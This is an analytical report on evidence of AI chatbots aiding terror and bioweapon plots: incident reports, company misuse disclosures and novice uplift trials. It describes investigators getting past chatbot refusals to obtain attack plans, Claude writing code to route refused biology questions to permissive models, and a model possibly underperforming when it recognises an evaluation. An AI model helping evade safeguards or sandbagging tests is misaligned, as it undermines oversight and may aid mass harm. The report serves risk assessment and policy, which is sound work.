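If MP-IDSA is right about why the plots failed, a chatbot helps most with the part that was already easiest. It can gather published information, but it can't supply a laboratory. What it might supply is the practical advice that a novice would otherwise need from an experienced colleague, and nothing known about the Gujarat case shows whether it did. (Laboratory trials, which have their own chapter, test this directly.)

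The number of other chemical or biological plots that have involved a language model depends heavily on what one counts. Terrorism researchers would leave out a domestic poisoning in which the killer asked a chatbot about a drug, even though someone died. A count based on arrests would include people who asked a few questions and made nothing. Alexe fairly calls the Gujarat plot "an early example" of AI-assisted research into a toxin. It adds one plot to such a count, but the poison harmed no one.

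### Plots with bombs and other conventional weapons

Reports of chatbots in attack planning are more common outside the chemical and biological field. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, looked for cases in Europe and North America in which terrorists or violent extremists used generative AI to prepare an attack, excluding those who used it only for propaganda. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, which ICCT published in October 2026, reports at least eleven such plots since the beginning of 2025.

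The same study reports analysing twelve plots. One may date from before 2025, which would reconcile the two numbers, but ICCT's introduction does not explain the difference. The evidence also varies between cases. The study opens with a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege he used AI "in the potential planning", but most details were still secret when ICCT published.

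Eleven plots in 22 months is an average of one every two months. That doesn't show that chatbots cause plots or make them more dangerous, because ICCT selected the cases for their use of AI. For example, if 20 people planned attacks and half of all people their age used chatbots, about ten of the plotters would probably use chatbots too, even if the chatbots didn't help them.

ICCT's geographical limit excludes India and Nigeria, where some of the more serious reports come from. In November 2025, the month of Saiyed's arrest, an explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi killed several people, whereas the ricin plot killed no one. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremists online, found that a cell aligned with Al Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the attack. The attack counts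 as harm from AI only if that research contributed to the bomb, which the use of ChatGPT does not prove.

The most detailed claims about an armed group concern Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria. A researcher interviewed 27 former members in the summer of 2025 and early 2026, and gives an account of the results in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. These appear to be the interviews that ICCT attributes to a research project at the University of Cambridge. The former members said that they had used leading AI systems since 2023 to:

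- work out how to use captured weapons;
- make bombs more lethal;
- develop new tactics and study attacks that had failed;
- improve their security.

They also said AI had played an important part in learning to turn drones into weapons. One former commander said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." ICCT adds that jihadist groups have given their regional affiliates training and guidelines on generative AI.

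Interviews like these can reveal uses that would never reach an incident database. If a bomb kills more people because its maker consulted a chatbot, the deaths go into the casualty figures for the war, and nobody outside the group knows about the chatbot. Some of the worst harm from AI could therefore already have happened without appearing in any record of AI harm.

But the interviews can't show how many deaths that might be. The researcher spoke to former members, who were describing events from memory and may have exaggerated how advanced the group was. Boko Haram also had bombs, captured weapons and experienced fighters long before 2023, so former members who say AI helped can't know how the group would have fought without it.

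Even so, the account resembles the cyber cases, in which AI mostly made capable attackers faster and more effective. An established insurgency already has weapons, money and people willing to carry out attacks, so advice that makes an attack slightly more effective can soon lead to deaths. The same advice helps a lone plotter without these resources much less. The researcher says the cases haven't reached the level of the catastrophic, mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts warn about, although small gains could add up to new abilities.

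### Four chatbots under covert test

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help somebody plan an attack. It did not tell their developers about the tests. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, reports that all four helped, in less than 12 hours each.

GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario in which a bomb causes mass casualties, and the other two to an attack on the electricity grid. Neither scenario involved a chemical or biological weapon. All four chatbots blocked the investigators at times, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got around this with common techniques. They then checked the results through research, site visits and interviews with experts. FedScoop's *Claude,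 ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the experts confirmed the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect.

The test is good evidence that safeguards on leading chatbots could fail against a determined user in spring 2026. All four chatbots failed, and one failure would have been enough to show this. The sample is too small to estimate how often the safeguards fail or to rank the chatbots. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic on both points.

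The investigators put the plans together from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. Some of the answers contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and an attack date that didn't match any scheduled event. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* also notes that GAO did not test every instruction or assess whether a real attack would succeed.

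A larger problem, as Anthropic objected, is that GAO had no comparison group without a chatbot. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was beyond the scope of its investigation. It acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" but says the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. Chatbots summarise scattered material quickly, so the speed-up is plausible, but the test doesn't show how large it was.

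OpenAI's response shows why a low failure rate may not protect against a persistent user. The company reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which it said generally refused more often and gave safer answers. No independent party has verified this. FedScoop reports that OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, the failure rate was below 1%, yet GAO still got information it considered useful for an attack. An attacker can ask hundreds of questions and ignore the refusals. They can also combine answers that each look harmless, so a count of policy violations may miss some of the help they received.

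Unlike GAO's investigators, a real plotter would also have to obtain materials, build something that works and avoid arrest. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. A real attacker would already have had his plan by then, although the company might still have been able to alert the police in time.

Tech Against Terrorism tested more broadly whether models would help terrorists. According to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*, it put 627 questions, including some about chemical and biological weapons, to 162 models. Of the 134 models it ranked, only two passed, both from Anthropic. Another 41 gave at least four answers that terrorists could use without further information, and 24 of those 41 answered fully even when the user claimed to be a terrorist who intended mass harm.

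The worst results came from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, after users had removed the safeguards. A strict refusal policy at one company therefore does little to stop an attacker who knows where to find a permissive model, although that model may be less capable. But not every attacker looks for one; the cell in New Delhi reportedly used ChatGPT.

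## Biological misuse seen by AI companies on their own services

AI companies can see what their customers ask about biology, so they may notice interest in weapons long before anyone makes one. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. In September Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Neither account links the requests to an injury.

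### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic described five biological cases in the same September publication as its cyber cases. In all five, the users had got around Anthropic's restrictions on which countries can use Claude. The table summarises what Anthropic disclosed about each case.

| Subject | Apparent user | Help from Claude | Model | Safeguards | Uplift claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Virologists planning work at a military institute | Editing of research documents | Not named | Blocked a grant application | No estimate |
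| Bird flu | Researcher with a credible institution | Study planning, data analysis, editing | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work off stronger models | Limited |
| Orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox | Applicant at a state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application | Opus 5 | Did not block it | No estimate |
| Venoms | Researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of venom molecules and software for designing new ones | Not named | Blocked little | No estimate |
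| Toxins | Researcher in a national programme | Toxin research on a computer, progress reports | Not named | Blocked little | No estimate |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biological classifier, a filter for dangerous content, blocked a request for help with a grant application. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or enhanced property. This research can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous.

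Anthropic linked the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Its developers had set it up to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that diverted biology questions to more permissive models, because the developers presented the task as reducing excessive refusals. It also edited documents from the chikungunya project, which by then seemed to have gone beyond a proposal. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not name the competitor's model or say whether it had answered.

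The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The project was at an early stage, but labels in the data suggested that the research group had samples of the virus. Anthropic describes the uplift as "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". This understates the help, since few scientists would call designing a study clerical. The researcher may still have gained little, because someone with a laboratory and the virus could probably plan the work without Claude.

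In the orthopoxvirus case, Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifier allowed this because the research was dual-use and explicitly aimed at weakening a virus. The applicant had accessed Claude through a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

An hour is very fast for a grant application, but writing the application is a small part of such a project. If Claude saved four weeks on a three-year project, the project would finish less than 3% sooner. A better hypothesis could matter more than the time saved, but Anthropic doesn't say how good this one was.

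The venom project's stated purpose was to find new painkillers and antidepressants, although some of the molecules could also paralyse. Many toxins are both medically useful and dangerous. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraines. In the other toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in quarterly progress reports.

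Anthropic says its classifier let most of this work through because the company designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge specialists who study new molecules. Anthropic banned both accounts for breaking its rules on location.

Anthropic concludes that its classifiers "robustly guard" the subjects they cover, citing the chikungunya and bird flu cases. The classifiers stopped the grant application and kept the bird flu researcher away from the strongest models. But Claude still helped with both projects, by editing documents for the chikungunya project and through weeks of work on weaker models for the bird flu project.

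### About 35 research efforts in 30 days

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The company didn't say how many had that potential, or how many similar projects it would find at American or European institutions, where laboratories also study dangerous viruses. The count therefore doesn't show that the institutions in the search do more worrying research than others.

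Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers do significant dual-use work and routinely evade its controls to use Claude for it. It does not take the cases as evidence that Claude is currently contributing to an imminent biological threat. The help the researchers received ranged from organising documents to what Anthropic calls "true research assistance and acceleration".

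### Hundreds of ChatGPT users

*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), published by Gizmodo, summarises a Wall Street Journal report whose sources included current and former employees of AI companies. The Journal reported that "hundreds" of users worldwide had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons. Experts on biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". The instructions were simple enough for a high-school student to follow.

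Pearl dates the requests to the summer of 2025, but The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that they have continued since then. Accounts of the Journal's report also describe requests from early 2026. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, one user asked how to make ricin and said something about killing his parents, and ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions.

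OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the police. Its stated policy is to report conversations when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. A user who asks for a poison and mentions killing his parents seems a plausible case for reporting, though he could have been joking or testing the chatbot. US law generally lets the company decide whether to report.

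The company also replied that it trains its models to refuse such requests and evaluates them before release. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* quotes a spokesperson saying that the company's safety measures have become "significantly stronger". The answers that experts reviewed may therefore be weak evidence of what ChatGPT would tell the same users today.

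The Decoder reports that OpenAI executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that could block health researchers. OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. It lowered that rating in the autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the model's release.

The users' intentions are often unclear. The Journal found similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok, and Mediafax reports that people familiar with those exchanges could not tell whether they were real attempts to make weapons or tests of the chatbots. Pearl reads the report as strongly implying that the ChatGPT requests came from ordinary use, not organised tests. Even so, some of those users may have been curious, writing a novel or testing the safeguards.

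ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion requests a day, according to Digi24, a Romanian news channel. If 500 people had each sent 20 dangerous requests in a year, their requests would make up about one in 90 million of the year's total. This volume makes such people hard to find. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless request in a million would still produce about 2,500 false alarms a day. OpenAI says it built a system in 2025 to identify users who might be trying to develop biological weapons, but someone still has to decide which warnings to take seriously.

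The experts rated the accuracy of the answers, not what the users could have done with them. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) describes tests in which biosecurity specialists questioned chatbots. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Specialists can recognise a dangerous answer, but their tests can't show how often other people ask for one, which OpenAI's records can help estimate. Neither source shows whether a novice could carry out the instructions, and experts told the New York Times that an attack would still take significant expertise.

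*AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), the OECD monitor's entry on the Journal's report, has a machine-written summary that describes the instructions as "detailed and accurate", although the reviewers had said this only of some answers. The summary also leaves out that most of the questions were about poisons.

### Civilian science or a weapons programme

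Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists in its five cases intended harm. Leong (2026) claims much more in the title *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it was "not possible to determine" what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. All the pathogens in the cases are public health threats somewhere, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement isn't suspicious in itself either, since the US military also funds infectious disease research to protect its troops.

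Koblentz thinks that hiding one's identity can be a sign of a weapons programme, but anyone in a blocked country has to get around the block to use Claude. Another expert, who spoke anonymously, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers wanting the help their American and European colleagues already had.

Invented figures can illustrate how far concealment is evidence of a weapons programme. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 virology projects in the blocked countries serves a weapons programme. If both kinds of project use Claude equally often, 1 in 1,000 of the projects that get around the block will also serve one, so evading the block is no evidence of a weapons programme. Asking for vague wording in reports, as the toxin researcher did, could be stronger evidence. If half of the weapons projects and 5% of the others asked for it, about 1% of the projects that asked would serve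 a weapons programme, which is ten times the original share, and the other 99% would be innocent.

Anthropic argues that skilled weapons developers hide their purpose, so an open threat usually comes from someone less sophisticated. Some scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme believed they were doing basic or defensive work. This is a good reason not to rely on what users say about their intentions, and it means that no conversation with Claude could rule out that a scientist is contributing to a weapons programme.

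Koblentz would want to know a researcher's publication record, institution and funding, and whether the country has an active weapons programme. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries because publishing them could harm people who may have done nothing wrong. This is reasonable, but outsiders therefore lack most of the information they would need to check the company's suspicions.

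### What the companies cannot see

The misuse a company finds depends on what it looks for. Anthropic's classifier blocked the chikungunya application but let the toxin work through, and the company banned the two toxin researchers for evading its location rules. A scientist doing the same work in a country where Claude is available would not have broken those rules. The five cases therefore can't show the global distribution of dangerous biological research.

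Some customers also have agreements under which the company doesn't keep their conversations. The chikungunya platform used a service with such an agreement to hide its users' questions, and those users could still reach Claude through that service after the bans. When the platform diverted a question to another company's model, Anthropic couldn't see the answer.

Open-weight models run on users' own computers, so the developer has no record of how they are used. If a company improves its safeguards and its most determined users move to one of these models, the company will record less misuse even though those users are still asking the same questions.

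The Journal's evidence has a different bias from Anthropic's. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, while the Journal relied partly on what current and former employees were willing to disclose, and people are more likely to tell a reporter about an alarming answer than about refusals.

### Commercial and political interests

Anthropic's account supports policies that also suit its business. The company argues that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users that check customers' identities and retain some of their data. In the same publication, it accuses Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities without permission and warns that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copies. Cases of foreign state laboratories evading its controls make both arguments more persuasive.

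This interest is a reason to want independent checks, but it doesn't make the cases false. Anthropic also admits that Claude wrote code for evading its own safeguards, that a banned operator returned within days, and that its classifier let a reseller's customer draft an application for work with live orthopoxviruses. A company that wanted only to advertise its safeguards would probably have left out these embarrassing details.

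Google Threat Intelligence Group published such evidence two days before Anthropic, which said that to its knowledge no private company had previously done so. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* quotes Google's account of a person who tried to get Gemini to provide a "complete, step-by-step technical guide for synthesizing weaponised biological agents".

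That request is far more explicit than anything in Anthropic's five cases. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said that users don't announce "in a comic book kind of way" that they want a biological weapon, but Google's user nearly did. By Anthropic's reasoning, such openness makes him less likely to be a sophisticated developer, though he could still be dangerous if a chatbot gave him what he lacked.

### The case for publishing

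The best reason for AI companies to publish misuse attempts is that almost nobody else can see them. Laboratory trials can't measure how many people want a weapon, and incident databases include a plot only after police or journalists discover it. Company records can reveal interest earlier, when there may still be time to act.

Anthropic's cases, though few, show weaknesses in safeguards. Researchers can take refused questions elsewhere, and a filter built for novices doesn't resolve how to handle specialists. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company for catching the attempts and publishing them. But he warned that these efforts were voluntary, and that no US government policy requires developers to assess advanced models for biological risks at the level of national security.

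Regular figures would be more useful to risk modellers than a handful of selected cases. Companies could publish how many users their systems flagged, how many still seemed dangerous after a specialist had reviewed the conversations, how many received substantial help and how many the company reported to the authorities. "Hundreds of users" is only a rough estimate of the first number. Independent reviewers could also test the company's conclusions by inspecting the withheld details in confidence, which would protect the scientists' names.

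A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 would require developers of advanced models to tell the Commerce Department within seven days about safety incidents that involve biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats, according to DonanımHaber, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. What companies had to report would depend largely on how an incident is defined. A user who asks for ricin and talks about killing his parents would probably count, while a virologist who uses Claude to write a grant application might not.

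## Laboratory trials of whether language models help novices

AI companies' records show that people ask chatbots about biological weapons, but not what those people could do with the answers. Laboratory trials with harmless tasks can help show this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Novices with language models were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks than novices with only the internet, though those with models tended to get further with each task.

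### 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks

The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to a group with language models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet only. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

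Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, for five tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- keeping human cells alive and growing
- assembling pieces of DNA
- producing a harmless virus
- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample

Together, the tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial's main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three middle tasks, which Hong and colleagues call the "core sequence".

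Staff gave the participants goals but no instructions. Each person worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The internet group could watch videos and read forums, but filters blocked language models and the AI summaries in search results. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, after its release in August, GPT-5. The models ran without safety classifiers.

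The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team registered its main outcome before the trial began. It later lowered the target for virus production, but before learning who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but, according to Hong and colleagues, no authority over the design.

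### Results by task

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The table shows the results by task. Some of the percentages are calculated from the ratios and differences Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
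| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

The strongest evidence that AI helped comes from the cell-growing task. If AI made no difference, a gap in success rates at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding against 63% of the control group. Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so that result needs some caution. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

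AI was least useful for assembling DNA. The models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group, but was no quicker to ask for the right ones.

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate findings would be. A statistical model that allows for this gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

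Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video of someone handling cells may teach a beginner things that are hard to put into words. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group became more confident that the models would have helped them.

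### What a ratio of 1.42 can mean

Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together after seeing the results. They used a Bayesian model, which starts from a broad range of plausible effects and narrows it using the data. They estimate that a novice with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without it. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62.

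Suppose that 20 of every 100 novices would succeed at a task with only the internet. The number who would succeed with AI is then:

- 15 if the ratio is 0.74, so AI does harm
- 20 if it is 1, so AI makes no difference
- 28 if it is 1.42
- 52 if it is 2.62, so AI more than doubles the success rate

All four are compatible with the data but not equally likely. The statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little, and values near the middle of the interval are more likely than those at the ends. The trial therefore doesn't support the claim that language models are useless to novices in a laboratory, but it is evidence against very large average effects, at least for the models of mid-2025.

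Gains at successive steps can multiply, as in the earlier example of a four-step attack. Three independent tasks with a gain of 1.42 each would give a combined gain of about 2.9 (1.42³), but the same model estimates a ratio of only 1.32 for the core sequence. The tasks were not independent, since participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus, and people who are good at one laboratory task are probably good at others.

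### What a 5% success rate does to a trial

Hong and colleagues planned for a statistical power of 90%, meaning a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected if it was real. They expected 18.8% of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4% of the AI group (about 31 people) to complete the core sequence. Outside forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed it.

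Five people in the internet group succeeded, so the AI group would have needed 13 successes for the difference to be significant under the trial's own test. Ten successes with AI, twice as many as without it, would not have been enough. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

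A trial would need about 700 people, 350 in each group, to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. A trial that large would cost far more than this one, and *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on a test of when models refuse biological requests, describes uplift studies as "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained". Researchers could choose easier tasks so that more people succeed, but those tasks would be less like the work that a weapon requires. Scoring partial progress is cheaper, but many attackers who get further than before would still fail.

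### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory were given three days to put a gene into bacteria and get them to produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

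Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who didn't have it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, bringing the totals to four and two, although the paper gives the internet group's total as three. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so the second attempts don't show what people could do alone.

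Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should record in detail how people use AI and where it helps or fails, rather than aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could talk and see through a camera told volunteers to press red buttons that the equipment did not have. This problem seemed to disappear with o1, but o1's long answers slowed people down.

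Testing five people is enough to discover a problem like the red buttons, but too few to show a government or a developer how much more dangerous a language model makes a novice, which is a number that a risk model needs. Hong and colleagues collected evidence on both the problems novices had and the size of the model's effect. Their records of wrong DNA sequences help explain why AI did not raise the success rate for that task.

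### Trials on paper and on computers

In the first trials, participants only had to write plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of these trials from 2024. RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with a language model and some without, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild benefit, which was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

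Later models helped novices much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with language models also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

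Their main models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which Hong and colleagues' participants could also use. Better models therefore can't explain why 4.16 is so much larger than 1.42, but the difference in tasks probably can. A language model can answer a multiple-choice question by itself, and the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. A novice only has to copy the answer to such a question, but still has to do laboratory work by hand.

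The 4.16 figure also has weaknesses. Only ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, using AI on some questions and not on others, and a few participants found questions from two of the tests online. *Uplift* also means something different in each trial. Zhang and colleagues measured correct answers, while Hong and colleagues measured successful laboratory work, so ranking the trials by their ratios would mean little. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main term because the term does not specify what a study measures or how.

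Developers run trials too, and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 Anthropic trial with eight to ten people in each group, in which Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports a different series of Anthropic trials, with ratios of 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below a threshold of 2. If these trials had equally small groups, they could not distinguish 1.97 from 2.

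Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.6 made more critical errors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that the decline may not be real, because a model that recognises a trial may underperform in it.

### Thresholds instead of an average effect

An estimate such as 1.42 is not enough to determine how much uplift is too much. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, propose that researchers decide this before a trial begins by specifying who should take part, what kind of attack the plans should cover and how large an improvement would matter. The researchers then check whether the model crosses each threshold they set.

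In a trial of a model that had not yet been released, 527 people with little or no relevant training wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some had only the internet, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and used it to revise the plan on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had been written or revised with the model.

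| Question | Threshold | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model improve plans? | Significant gain of at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans | Not reached | Not reached |
| Does it teach as well as an expert? | In at least 10% of the sample | 69%, reached | 19%, reached |
| Does it give technical instructions? | For more than 70% of plans | 97.8%, reached | 96%, reached |
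| How likely is the plan to deliver a weapon? | 55% chemical, 26% biological | 11%, not reached | 7%, not reached |
| How likely are mass casualties? | 3% chemical, 4% biological | 11%, reached | 2.6%, not reached |

Only radiological plans improved materially. Amazon changed the model before its wider release, and in a second test it no longer crossed the thresholds.

The thresholds for the last two questions come from past plots. Of 387 chemical plots in a historical database, 214 led to the use of an agent, and 11 of those caused at least 100 casualties. For the plans in the study, the experts put the average chances of delivery and of mass casualties both at 11%, as if nearly every delivered weapon would cause mass casualties, whereas about one in twenty did in the historical cases. The chemical result may therefore reflect how experts judge written plans more than it reflects the model.

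Despite its name, the framework's main test still compares the average scores of groups with and without the model. The question about expert teaching, which all four types of weapon passed, looks at the top performers, but only among people who had the model, so it can't show whether AI made the difference.

Average scores can barely change even when AI helps a few people produce workable plans. Suppose that experts score plans from 0 to 100 and that only a plan above 80 could work. Without AI, all 100 people score 40. With AI, 95 of them score 38 and the other five score 85. The average rises only to 40.35, but the number of workable plans rises from zero to five.

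The scores of the few best performers may be a better guide to the threat than the average score. A plan that is half right usually fails completely, so its score overstates its chance of success. If scores were true probabilities of success, a hundred people with a 5% chance each would pose the same threat as five people who are certain to succeed, because both groups give five expected successes. Real attackers also aren't a random sample of novices, and a group can give the hardest work to its most capable member.

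The best performers may be the people who need AI least. In Hong and colleagues' trial, five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core sequence, so AI did not visibly increase the number of top performers. Comparisons of top performers are also the hardest to make, because there are so few of them. Zhang and colleagues report scores separately for the top half of their participants, but that group is far too broad if the concern is one person in a hundred.

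### From volunteers to attackers

The trial by Hong and colleagues was in some ways much easier than an attack would be. The participants had a working laboratory and all the materials they needed, didn't have to hide, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. The share of novices who could make a dangerous virus with AI must therefore be much lower than 5.2%. The ratio of 1.42 isn't necessarily too high, however, because the trial left out planning and obtaining materials, and a model that works mainly through text might help more with those than with growing cells.

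Motivation could change the results in either direction. The participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, but 25 dropped out or missed too many sessions, and an attacker might be more persistent. The rules also stopped participants from studying the tasks at home, which an attacker would surely do. But extra persistence would also help people without AI, so it could raise both success rates without changing the ratio between them.

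Working in a group might help novices more than AI does. If 6.6% of novices can complete the core sequence with only the internet, a group of five novices chosen at random has about a 29% chance (1 − 0.934^5) of including at least one who can. That is more than four times one novice's chance, whereas Hong and colleagues estimate a 1.42-fold increase from AI. Group members could also divide the tasks. Recruiting a trained biologist would help even more, but it brings a risk of exposure that asking a chatbot may not.

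The effect of AI over months instead of weeks is less clear. The AI group was ahead at almost every step when the trial ended, so more of its members might have finished given more time. But the internet group might also have caught up. If AI mainly saves time, the gap in success rates would shrink with a longer deadline, and an attacker would benefit by finishing sooner. That could still matter, because police would have less time to discover the project.

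Hong and colleagues tested the models without safety classifiers, so refusals do not explain their result. Ordinary users of the same models might get less help. However, 89.6% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the safeguards. Some of these participants had experience testing language models, so other novices might find it harder.

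Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Gupta and colleagues exclude anyone with substantial training because such people could already plan an attack without AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist who wants to work with viruses already knows how to handle equipment and notice mistakes, so he may mainly lack correct information. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more from AI, but their participants were nearly all beginners.

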